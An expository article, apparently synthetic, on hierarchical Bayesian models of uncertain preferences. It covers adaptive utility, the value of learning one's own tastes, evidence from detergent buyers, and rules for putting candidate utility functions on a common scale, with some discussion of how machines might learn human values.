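# Hierarchical Bayesian models of uncertain preferences and the learning of human values

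## Utility functions, priors and the added level

In a hierarchical Bayesian model of preferences, what a person wants is unknown and has a probability distribution, which is updated by Bayes' rule using evidence from what the person does. The model is hierarchical because it has several levels of probabilities. Some describe a person's choices, some the tastes behind those choices, and some how tastes vary between people. Economists have used such models to study shoppers trying new products, and computer scientists have used them to design software that acts for its users. They are also one candidate for teaching machines about human values, which people find hard to write down but show, at least in part, through their behavior.

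### What a utility function is

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the option a person prefers has the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

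If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order stays the same. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Advising someone therefore requires measuring the gaps between these values as well as knowing how the person ranks the outcomes.

Lotteries can measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she has no preference between the two. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The choice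 of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and each new number is four times the old one plus one.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions has a utility function, and that the function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, gives a function that represents the same preferences. Houlding's doctoral thesis, *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008), lists four such conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries. Her preferences are not circular. No prize is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it determines her choice. Finally, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change her preference between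 them. Critics attack this last condition, known as independence, far more than the others.

The theorem also explains why the two sets of utilities in the umbrella example lead to different advice. A linear rescaling that takes 0 to 2 and 10 to 8 would put the encumbered walker at 5, but the second set has 4. The two sets therefore represent the preferences of two different people.

A utility scale is thus like a temperature scale, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. A 10 on Alice's scale therefore can't be compared with a 10 on Bob's, even if the two agree about every lottery. For one of them the holidays might range from terrible to wonderful, while for the other they might all be bad to similar degrees.

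### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayes' rule, the prior is the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence is observed. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Each hypothesis's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one.

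Suppose a new colleague is choosing from a bowl of apples and bananas in an office kitchen. An observer thinks there is a 30% chance that she is a banana person, who takes a banana 80% of the time, and a 70% chance that she is an apple person, who takes a banana 20% of the time. She takes a banana. Before she chose, the chance that she was a banana person and would take a banana was 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that she was an apple person and would take a banana was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. These add up to 0.38, and 0.24 divided by 0.38 is about 0.63, so the observer now thinks there is about a 63% chance that she is a banana person.

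The same calculation is quicker with odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes the rule as multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival. Here the odds start at 3 to 7, the ratio is 80% to 20%, or 4, and the odds become 12 to 7. A second banana would make them 48 to 7, a probability of about 87%.

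Scientists often like this way of arguing because people who start from different priors can still agree on the likelihoods. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a test detects a disease. Likelihoods are harder to agree on for preferences. The 80% figure is an assumption about how reliably people take what they like, and an observer who gets it wrong will update by the wrong amount each time someone takes a banana.

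### From known tastes to uncertain ones

Ordinary decision theory has a place for uncertainty, but only about the world. Write r for an outcome, d for a decision, P(r|d) for the probability that d leads to r, and u(r) for the utility of r. The best decision is the one with the largest value of

Σ u(r) P(r|d),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Everything the decision maker does not know is inside P. The function u is fixed, and she knows it.

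Houlding finds this implausible and asks why anyone would test-drive a car if she already knew how much she would like it. The example is not conclusive, since a driver may be learning about the car, such as whether it rattles or how it brakes, rather than about herself. But she surely learns something about herself too. She can read the exact firmness of the seats in the brochure and still not know whether she will enjoy sitting in them.

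The remedy is to replace u(r) with u(r|θ), the utility of outcome r if the person's true utility parameter is θ. This parameter determines which utility function she has. In the kitchen example it takes two values, one for banana people and one for apple people. Elsewhere it may be a long list of weights on price, comfort, speed and so on. We then give θ a probability distribution, as we would for tomorrow's weather. Averaging the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, gives what the literature calls adaptive utility.

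Houlding calls θ the "state of mind", as opposed to the state of nature. In a bet on a horse race, the state of nature determines which horse wins, and the state of mind determines how much the winnings are worth to the bettor. θ has no causal influence on what she gets, but the two can be correlated. Houlding gives the example of a cake shop whose owner is good at guessing what the day's customers will like, so carrot cake is more likely to be on the counter when a customer prefers it.

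This reading of θ also assumes that she cannot choose θ, just as she cannot decide to prefer apples, and that θ is fixed. New evidence changes beliefs about θ but not θ itself. Someone whose tastes are changing, and who is not just discovering them, needs a different model.

### The ladder of levels

The whole construction is a ladder, with the data at the bottom.

| Rung, from the bottom up | What it is | In the office kitchen |
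|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | What the person did, with a probability that depends on θ | She took a banana |
| θ | The utility parameter of one person | Whether she is a banana person |
| φ | The hyperparameter, which governs the distribution of θ across people | The share of banana people in the office |
| Distribution over φ | The hyperprior | How probable each possible share is |

From here on, "one added level" means a probability distribution over θ, placed on top of the utility function. The watcher who put 30% on "banana person" had only one added level, because she treated the 30% as fixed. If she is unsure what share of the office prefers bananas and puts a distribution on that share, she has a second added level. She can then learn about one colleague from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical models* shows the effect with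 bags of marbles. After seeing several bags that are mostly blue, a learner with the shared level expects blue from an unopened bag, while a learner without it has no reason to expect any particular color.

Statistics texts often count levels differently, even when they use the same letters. Stern's (2019) course slides, *Bayesian Statistical Analysis (Part 2)*, call the distribution of the data given θ the first level of the hierarchy and the distribution of θ given φ the second, so one added level here is Stern's second level. *Choice of Hierarchical Priors* leaves the data out of the count and describes a prior in two stages, which match the two added levels here. These texts differ only in where they start counting, but a reader can easily think they disagree about how many levels a problem needs.

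Houlding uses the example of the traveller and her lotteries to justify calling a model with just one added level hierarchical. On a scale from 0 to 1, her utility for Bangkok is itself a probability: the chance of Cardiff at which she has no preference between the options. If she is unsure whether that chance is 3/4 or 1/2, and puts odds on each, she has a probability distribution over a probability. Bayesian statisticians have long built hierarchical priors this way.

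### Who is uncertain, and about whom

Richard Cyert, an economist, and Morris DeGroot, a statistician, introduced the idea in a 1975 paper, "Adaptive Utility", but for a long time few people took it further. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013), first presented in 2000, brought it into computer science. Boutilier (2003) then asked under what conditions averaging over utility functions gives sensible decisions, and named the average "expected expected utility". Meanwhile, a separate line of work had developed on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed sequences of actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this problem in 2000.

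These models were intended for different users. In the simplest case, a person is uncertain about their own preferences. Houlding's running example is a woman buying fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it. Her best evidence would come from eating it, but she has to buy it first.

An analyst advising a client, by contrast, has to learn someone else's tastes, mostly from answers to questions. Chajewska and Koller worked with data on prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the choice of test, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. This gives 108 distinct outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten an hour, so a complete interview would take more than six hours, and practitioners reported that inconsistent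 answers became much more common after the first few questions. With a distribution over utility functions learned from earlier patients, the analyst can ask fewer questions.

A machine that learns by watching a human may have no interview to draw on, only a record of choices she made for her own reasons. Boutilier mentions that such a system might use its beliefs about a user to make decisions on her behalf or to predict her behaviour. Both the machine and the analyst also face a complication that the woman with the banana does not, because the person they are studying may be unsure of her own θ. In that case, her choices reflect what she currently believes about her tastes, and those beliefs may be wrong.

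### Preferences and values

A model that accurately predicts a person's choices can still be a poor guide to acting on their behalf. For example, a smoker who wants to quit might buy a packet every morning and pay every January for a course to help him stop. Preference learning infers what someone would choose or rank higher, and from his cigarette purchases it will correctly conclude that he will buy another packet tomorrow. An assistant that learned only from those purchases might have cigarettes delivered to him. Value learning aims to infer what he cares about, including where his choices fail to serve it.

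This reflects an old disagreement about what a preference is. On one view, popular among economists, preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement about what is better or more desirable, which explains choices but is not identical to them. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that one person needs several rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. On Sen's view, it is not obvious which ranking θ should represent. Asking the smoker does not solve the problem, because he may well rank the smoke-free life higher on a questionnaire. Even preference learning then gives two answers, depending on whether the data record what he says he would choose or what he does.

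Both projects use the formula u(r|θ), but they differ in what θ means and in how they assume θ is linked to behaviour. The assumed link can greatly change what an observer infers. Suppose the odds are initially even that the man values smoking rather than being free of it. If an observer assumes that someone who values smoking buys a packet on 95% of mornings, and someone who values quitting on 10%, a single purchase moves the odds to 9.5 to 1 in favour of smoking. If the observer instead allows for addiction, and assumes that a man who values quitting still buys on 90% of mornings, a full week of purchases, treated as independent, moves the odds only to about 3 to 2. Observing more purchases would help very little, and the receipt for the January course is probably stronger evidence than all of them.

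## Choosing when one's own utility function is uncertain

The woman who has never eaten a banana needs a rule for choosing her lunch.

Houlding scores each decision d by its adaptive utility,

au(d) = E_θ[u(d|θ)].

Here E_θ is the average over her current beliefs about θ. If a banana is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to her, its adaptive utility is 0.5, which is lower than that of an apple she knows to be worth 0.6.

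Cyert and DeGroot defined adaptive utility slightly differently from Houlding. Their function takes both the outcome and θ as arguments, and Houlding's is the average of that function over θ. Both definitions lead to the same choices. But under Cyert and DeGroot's, learning changes only the decision maker's beliefs, while under Houlding's it also changes the utility function, because the average depends on those beliefs.

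Houlding's comparison with a hierarchical prior helps show when the extra level will matter. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance. For a bet on a single toss the coins are equivalent, since the probability of heads is 1/2 either way. But anyone who sees the second coin land once knows how it will land next time, while a toss of the fair coin doesn't help predict the next one. The untried banana is like the second coin because tasting it once helps a person predict how much they will enjoy another.

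### The argument for averaging

Instead of averaging, she could plan for the worst θ or act on the most likely one. Houlding's case for averaging is Theorem 4.2.1, which uses the four conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and two more from Anscombe and Aumann, who extended the theory to bets without agreed odds, such as horse races. The first addition, monotonicity, is that a bet gets better if the prize for one horse gets better and nothing else changes. The second, reversal, is that if a prize depends on both a race and a roulette wheel, their order doesn't matter.

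Suppose she accepts all six conditions and has probabilities for θ. The theorem says that au is then the only function, up to a positive linear transformation, with these two properties:

1. She likes d₁ at least as much as d₂ exactly when au(d₁) ≥ au(d₂).
2. A lottery that yields d₁ with probability p and d₂ otherwise has adaptive utility p·au(d₁) + (1 − p)·au(d₂).

The argument applies the conditions twice, first with θ fixed. If she knew her θ, her preferences would satisfy the conditions, so a utility function u(·|θ) exists for each θ. Averaging these functions gives au. The second property follows because expectations are linear.

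To establish the first property, Houlding treats the utility values themselves as prizes. The banana becomes a ticket that yields 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the apple becomes one that yields 0.6 for certain. If her preferences among such tickets also satisfy the conditions, she has a utility function over these numbers. Provided the candidate functions share a common scale, which the next section discusses, that function can return each number unchanged. The utility of a ticket is then its expected number, which is the adaptive utility. The conditions allow only one utility function up to rescaling, so it must be the adaptive utility.

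A critic could accept the first application and reject the second, because the second involves gambles that nobody can play. The decision maker has to compare eating a banana as someone who loves them with eating an apple as someone who doesn't, and she cannot choose which person to be. Houlding replies that ordinary utility theory also relies on hypothetical choices, but concedes that this version requires more of them and leaves the decision maker to judge whether they make sense. If she refuses to make these comparisons, she may have no complete ranking of her options and will need a theory that works with ranges of utilities.

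The step that returns each number unchanged also needs more support than it may seem to. She could agree that 1 is better than 0.6 and 0.6 better than 0, and still value an even chance of 1 or 0 at less than 0.5. The way she arrives at the numbers rules this out. If 0.6 means that she is indifferent between the apple and a 60% chance of the best combination of fruit and taste, then the numbers already include any caution she feels. The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on those hypothetical comparisons.

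### One lunch and two lunches

If she buys lunch only once, the added level doesn't change what she should buy. Someone who knows that a banana is worth exactly 0.5 to her should buy the apple, and so should someone who thinks it is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability.

Now suppose that she buys lunch twice, that the utilities of the two lunches add up, and that eating one banana is enough to tell her whether she likes bananas.

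| Plan | First lunch | Second lunch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple both times | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Apple, then banana | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Banana, then whichever she prefers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The 0.8 is the average of two equally likely cases. If she likes the banana, she has another, which is worth 1. If she doesn't, she goes back to apples, which are worth 0.6. She should therefore start with the banana, even though she expects to enjoy it less than the apple. The woman who knows that bananas are worth 0.5 to her should never buy one.

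*Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment whose return is information. The more lunches she has ahead of her, the more useful that information can be. In Houlding's version of the example, an apple has utility 1 and a banana has utility either 0 or 2. With n lunches ahead, she should start with a banana if the probability that she dislikes them is below n/(n + 1). This threshold is 50% for one lunch and 90% for nine.

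To find the best plan in general, she starts with the last lunch, works out what she would buy given everything she might have learned by then, and moves back one lunch at a time. This quickly becomes laborious. In one of Houlding's examples, a manufacturer has a new system with two kinds of fault and only three decisions to make, but by the last decision it could have seen any of 10,000 fault histories. Houlding considers computation the greatest obstacle to using the theory.

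Cyert and DeGroot also believed that the prospect of learning should change her first choice even if she would learn the same thing whatever she chose. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, and in the lunch example it is. If a colleague will give her a slice of banana this afternoon anyway, she should buy the apple now and expect 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, compared with 1.3 if she starts with the banana.

But Houlding goes too far in concluding that she should then choose as if no information were coming, because information that she will get regardless can still matter when her first choice rules out later ones. Suppose the shop has no bananas until tomorrow, and sells a two-day pack of apples at a discount worth 0.05 to her. The pack commits her to apples on both days. Without the slice, she should buy the pack, because its expected utility is 1.25, compared with 1.2 if she buys a single apple today.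 If the slice is coming, she should buy a single apple, which then has an expected utility of 1.4 over the two days.

### The value of knowing one's tastes

The value of a piece of information is how much better she can expect to do by choosing after she gets it. For evidence X about her tastes, with no uncertainty about the world, Houlding's definition comes to

E_X[max au(d|X)] − max au(d),

where each maximum is over the available decisions. In the two-lunch example, knowing whether she likes bananas raises the second lunch from 0.6 to 0.8, so the knowledge is worth 0.2. The first banana is worth 0.5 as food and 0.2 as information, a total of 0.7, which beats the apple's 0.6.

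In problems like these, information never has negative value, since she can ignore it. It has no value if it could not change what she does, as when apples are already worth 1 to her. Houlding also shows that the same information never becomes more valuable by arriving later, because it can then improve fewer choices.

A single lunch may also be a poor guide to her tastes, perhaps because the banana was under-ripe. Suppose her impression is right 80% of the time. After a good impression, a second banana has an expected utility of 0.8, and after a bad one she returns to apples at 0.6. The second lunch now averages 0.7, so the information is worth 0.1. She gives up the same amount by not having an apple first, so she is indifferent between starting with a banana and starting with an apple.

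An agent's uncertainty about her own tastes can also reduce the value of learning facts about the world. For example, she might have to choose between two closed lunch boxes, one with an apple and one with a banana, where the fruit she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. If she knows which she prefers, looking inside raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If she has no idea, looking is useless, because she still wouldn't know which box to choose.

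Facts don't always become more valuable as people become surer of their tastes, as a counterexample from Houlding shows. Suppose the person choosing either likes both fruits equally or values one at 2 and the other at 0. The surer she is that she likes them equally, the less she gains by looking, and she gains nothing if she is certain.

### Trial aversion

Houlding calls a person trial averse about an outcome r if u(r|E[θ]) > au(r), meaning that r would be worth more to her if θ were known to equal its average than it is while θ is uncertain. This differs from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns uncertainty about what she will get. Someone who chooses a banana can be certain of getting it and still be uncertain how much she will like it.

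In one of Houlding's examples, θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and an apple is always worth 1. Three shoppers agree that a banana is exactly as good as an apple when θ = 2, but differ about the other two cases.

| Utility of a banana | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | Average | Attitude to trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ − 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Neutral |
| e^θ − e² + 1 | −3.7 | 1 | 13.7 | 3.7 | Seeking |
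| ln(θ/2) + 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Averse |

The third shopper should buy the apple. Houlding measures the strength of a shopper's reluctance by −(∂²u/∂θ²)/(∂u/∂θ), the standard measure of risk aversion with θ in place of the outcome. For the three shoppers, this is 0, −1 and 1/θ.

The measure's weakness is that it depends on how one numbers the states of mind. The third shopper averages her utilities just like the other two, and avoids the banana because she stands to lose about 0.7 and gain only 0.4. If we relabel her three states 0.3, 1 and 1.4, her utility becomes a straight line in θ and she counts as trial neutral, though her tastes, beliefs and choice are unchanged. So the concept is informative only when θ has a natural scale, as when it measures sensitivity to sweetness. Houlding suggests that people may become more trial averse with age, but offers this only as a hypothesis for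 psychologists and economists to test.

### Evidence from detergent buyers

Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane's *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996) fitted a closely related model to purchases of liquid detergent. Shoppers in the model don't know how good each brand is. They get noisy signals of a brand's quality from using it and from seeing advertisements for it.

*Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2015) sets out the rule by which a shopper updates her estimate of a brand's quality. If her initial uncertainty has variance σ₁² and the noise in each use has variance σ², then after N uses her estimate puts a weight of Nσ₁²/(Nσ₁² + σ²) on her average experience and the rest on her initial guess. If the two variances are equal, one use moves her estimate halfway from her initial guess to what she experienced, and three uses move it three quarters of the way to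 her average experience. She can learn more from trying an unfamiliar brand, but its uncertain quality also puts her off if she is risk averse.

*Learning Models*, a later survey by Erdem, Keane and Andrew Ching, reports that the model was fitted to 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 51 weeks. They could choose from seven brands, three of them introduced during the period covered by the data. Houlding, by contrast, describes the data as covering 3,000 households.

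The survey compares three models by their BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. A model that used weighted averages of past purchases and advertising exposure instead of Bayesian learning scored 7,531. A model of shoppers who learn but consider only the current purchase scored 7,384, and one in which they also plan ahead scored 7,378.

Almost all of the improvement therefore came from learning rather than from planning, the factor that makes the difference in the two-lunch example. Erdem and Keane found that planning improved the fit by a statistically significant amount, but that both learning models led to similar estimates and marketing advice. Planning seems to matter more for diapers, as Ching and colleagues report. The detergent data also gave little information about how far ahead shoppers look. The estimated weekly discount factor, the weight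 on next week's utility relative to this week's, was 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02. At two standard errors below that estimate, a shopper would value utility a year away about an eighth as much as utility now. Erdem and Keane gave up on estimating the factor and set it to 0.995.

The study is only indirect evidence for adaptive utility. As Houlding points out, its shoppers are uncertain about the brands, not their own tastes. They know how much they care about clean shirts but not which detergent will clean them. The good fit also does not prove that they were learning. *Learning Models* cites a result by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain implying that a flexible enough assumption about lasting differences between households could explain the same purchases.

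Erdem and Keane also found that risk aversion discouraged shoppers from buying unfamiliar brands. Houlding's term "trial aversion" only partly describes this effect, because in the version of the model that Ching and colleagues present, shoppers dislike both their uncertainty about a brand's average quality and the variation from one use to the next. Trying the brand reduces the uncertainty but not the variation.

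### The Allais paradox

Cyert and DeGroot had hoped that adaptive utility would also explain the Allais paradox. In the version that Houlding discusses, people first choose between £3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of £4,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people commonly take the certain £3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of £4,000 in the second.

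No utility function allows both choices. If £0 has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.2 × u(4,000), so u(3,000) is less than 0.8 × u(4,000).

Cyert and DeGroot argued that such paradoxes arise because the classical theory leaves out learning about one's preferences. Houlding rejects this, and seems to be right. Uncertainty about θ does not resolve the paradoxes by itself, because adaptive utility is also a utility function and leads to the same contradiction. For learning to explain the choices, a person's beliefs about θ would have to change between the two questions, but she has not been paid or given anything to try. She would have to learn about her tastes just from being offered the lotteries. Houlding thinks it more likely that people don't see what their choices imply.

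Houlding makes a similar objection to another of Cyert and DeGroot's examples, in which someone selling a house gets an offer at her asking price and no longer wants to sell at that price. The offer may well have changed her mind, but it is easier to see how she could learn from it about the housing market than about how much she likes money. Cyert and DeGroot also saw fads as a sign of learning, but Houlding thinks fads more often reflect actual changes in taste, which adaptive utility does not cover.

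### Can a choice confirm itself?

The colleague in the office kitchen may learn nothing about her tastes from being offered a choice, but perhaps she learns something from making one. A puzzle raised on the online forum LessWrong arises if she treats her own choice as evidence of what she likes, just as an observer would. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she likes bananas, and that people who like them take one 80% of the time, while others do so 20% of the time. If she takes the banana, the chance that she likes bananas rises to 80%, so the banana is worth 0.8 to her, more than the apple's 0.6. If she takes the apple, the chance falls to 20%, so the banana is worth only 0.2 and the apple is better. Whichever fruit she takes, her choice looks correct before she has tasted anything.

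She uses the wrong likelihoods. The figures of 80% and 20% describe people whose choices reflect what they like, but she chose by comparing 0.6 with 0.5, and the result of that comparison is the same whether or not she would enjoy a banana. Her choice is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should not change.

She could also notice the mistake in advance. If she plans to take the apple, she already knows that her probability of liking bananas will fall from 50% to 20%. But Houlding cites an argument by the statistician Michael Goldstein that a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Tasting a banana meets this condition, because it will move her to 100% or 0% with equal chance, which averages to 50%.

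Her own choice can be evidence if it reflects something her calculation left out. She might find her hand moving towards the banana because of a childhood memory she can't quite recall. She has then learned something from the impulse and should include it in her calculation. Once she has, she learns nothing more by acting on it.

To learn about her tastes, she needs evidence whose probability depends on θ even after we account for her beliefs and her choice, such as her experience of eating the banana. Cyert and DeGroot suggested that it may be enough for her to notice whether an experience was better or worse than she expected. A friend with similar tastes could also help, without her having to buy anything.

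If she always takes the apple and hears nothing from anyone else about the other fruit, she should still think there is a 50% chance that she would like it after a hundred lunches. She may be missing out on a fruit she would love. An observer who saw only her choices and assumed that she knew her own tastes would be almost certain that she disliked it.

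## Putting candidate utility functions on a common scale

The lunch calculations averaged a banana's utility of 1 under one taste with its utility of 0 under another. This assumes that both numbers are on the same scale, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to each candidate utility function separately and does not relate their units.

Houlding illustrates the problem with two decisions and two equally likely states of mind.

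| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Average | θ₂ tripled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Decision 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Decision 2 has the higher average at first. Tripling the θ₂ utilities doesn't change the preferences under θ₂, but it gives decision 1 the higher average.

Decision 2 is better by 2 units under θ₁, and decision 1 is better by 1 unit under θ₂, or by 3 after the tripling. With even odds, the decision with the larger advantage has the higher average utility, so the recommendation switches to decision 1 once its advantage under θ₂ exceeds 2. Adding a constant to every θ₂ number would not change the recommendation, as Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, because it raises both averages equally.

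Candidate utility functions are commensurable if it makes sense to compare their utilities across different values of θ. Suppose three combinations of an outcome and a state of mind have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. If the functions are commensurable, the decision maker is indifferent between getting the middle combination for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. Houlding's general definition calculates the probability of the best combination by dividing the middle utility by the highest, which works only if the lowest is 0. If the lowest were 2, the correct probability would be (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 50%.

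### The same best and worst outcomes

Boutilier pointed out that expected expected utility depends on the numerical scale chosen for each utility function. He proposed a condition called extremum equivalence, which requires the same outcome to be best, and the same outcome to be worst, under every θ. Each candidate function is then scaled to assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst.

Averaging now has a clear meaning. An outcome with a utility of 0.8 under θ₁ and 0.4 under θ₂ is as good as an 80% chance of the best outcome if θ₁ is correct and a 40% chance if θ₂ is correct. If θ₁ and θ₂ are equally likely, the outcome is like a two-stage gamble with a 60% overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the average utility of 0.6.

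Houlding considers the condition too strong for many problems because tastes can reverse. In the table above, decision 2 is the better option under θ₁ and the worse one under θ₂. One could add more extreme outcomes, such as winning a fortune and losing a leg, which would probably be better and worse than any fruit. Houlding also objects that the strength of preference for a third option may need to vary with θ, but extremum equivalence allows that, as the 0.8 and 0.4 show. A better objection is that the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes may depend on θ. A fortune may matter more to someone with expensive tastes, and setting the gap to 1 under both θ₁ and θ₂ rules this out.

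### Gambles over states of mind

In Houlding's own method, the decision maker judges the sizes of these gaps. She first picks the best and worst combinations of an outcome and a state of mind, and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. Then, for each θ, she decides what chance of the best combination would be just as good as the best outcome under that θ, and does the same for the worst outcome. The two numbers for each θ fix the scale of the whole function, so she doesn't have to consider every outcome under every θ.

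In one of Houlding's examples, a patient scores treatments from 0 to 1 for the mildness of their side effects, s, and for the speed of recovery, t. Under θ₁ she cares only about speed, so her utility is t. Under θ₂ she cares equally about both, so her utility is a rescaled version of (s + t)/2. The best combination is a perfect treatment under θ₁, and the worst is the worst possible treatment under θ₁. She judges that under θ₂ a perfect treatment would be worth 0.7 on this scale and the worst treatment 0.2. Her utility under θ₂ is therefore 0.5 × (s + t)/2 + 0.2. (Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.2, which would put the worst treatment at 0.3.)

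The same treatments are best and worst under both states of mind, so Boutilier's method also applies, but it can lead to a different choice. Suppose the odds on θ are even. Treatment A has fairly bad side effects and a quick recovery (s = 0.2, t = 0.7), and treatment B has no side effects but a slower recovery (s = 1, t = 0.5). With both functions scaled from 0 to 1, as in Boutilier's method, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.63. On Houlding's scale, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.54. Side effects count for less on Houlding's scale because the patient thinks that less is at stake under θ₂.

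The previous section described the objection that nobody can play these gambles. Houlding adds that if the decision maker could compare every combination, she would be back to knowing all her preferences outright, with more of them to consider than before. When θ has many possible values, Houlding thinks the task may be impossible, and the decision maker may have to choose utility functions simply because they have suitable properties.

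Describing the states of mind in familiar terms may help. Houlding suggests that in one state, bananas could be as nice as a person's favourite food, and in another, as bad as their least favourite. But this gives a common scale only if each of those two foods has the same utility in both states, which is Boutilier's assumption again.

### Loudness

A decision maker may not need to separate the scale of a candidate utility function from its probability. In *Loudness*, a technical note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) combine the two into a single number. They rescale each candidate function to run from 0 to 1 and multiply its probability by its original range. The candidate's loudness is this product divided by the sum of the products for all candidates.

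In the rescaling example, the ranges are 2 and 1 and both probabilities are 1/2. The products are 1 and 0.5, so θ₁ has a loudness of 2/3 and θ₂ a loudness of 1/3, and decision 2 wins. Tripling θ₂'s utilities changes the products to 1 and 1.5 and the loudnesses to 0.4 and 0.6, so decision 1 wins.

Raising the probability of θ₂ from 1/2 to 3/4 without changing the utilities would also give loudnesses of 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who thinks θ₂ is likely can therefore make the same decisions as someone who thinks it is less likely but more important. They will still agree after seeing the same evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of the loudnesses by the same likelihood ratio as the ratio of the probabilities. But loudness is not a degree of belief, so although θ₁ has a loudness of 2/3 before the tripling, anyone betting on whether θ₁ is true should still give it a probability of 1/2.

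*Loudness* shows how many free choices there are, but not how to make them. Fallenstein and Stiennon think people have intuitions about probabilities, but doubt that people always have intuitions about how strong preferences are under one hypothesis compared with another. They think the problem is worse for a machine that is learning someone else's utility function. The machine uses a utility function only because it describes the person's preferences, and nothing in those preferences determines whether they are twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

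### Equal range and equal variance

Philosophers study the same problem in the case of someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh what is at stake according to each. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord compare rules that set a common scale by making some statistic equal for every theory. One rule equalises the range, the gap between the highest and lowest utility. Another equalises the variance, which depends on how far the utility of every option is from the average. Neither rule requires the theories to agree on which option is best, as extremum equivalence does.

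Both rules produce a tie in the rescaling example. With equal ranges, each decision scores 1 under one state of mind and 0 under the other. With variances of 1, the scores are 1 and −1. Tripling the θ₂ numbers no longer changes the result, which is an improvement. But with only two options, both rules always favour whichever is better under the more probable θ.

A third option can separate them. Suppose decision 3 is worth 3 under θ₁ and 0 under θ₂.

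| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Average with equal ranges | Average with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Decision 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Decision 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

The range rule still gives a tie between the first two decisions, but the variance rule favours decision 2. If the probability of θ₂ were 52%, the range rule would favour decision 1 and the variance rule would still favour decision 2.

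It is odd that decision 3 makes a difference, because it is never better than decision 2. The range rule has a similar weakness. If decision 3 were worth 0 under θ₁ and 0.5 under θ₂, it would double the range under θ₁, and decision 1 would beat decision 2 by 0.75 to 0.5. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that someone could rig such a rule by adding impossible outcomes that are extreme under one theory and unimportant under the other.

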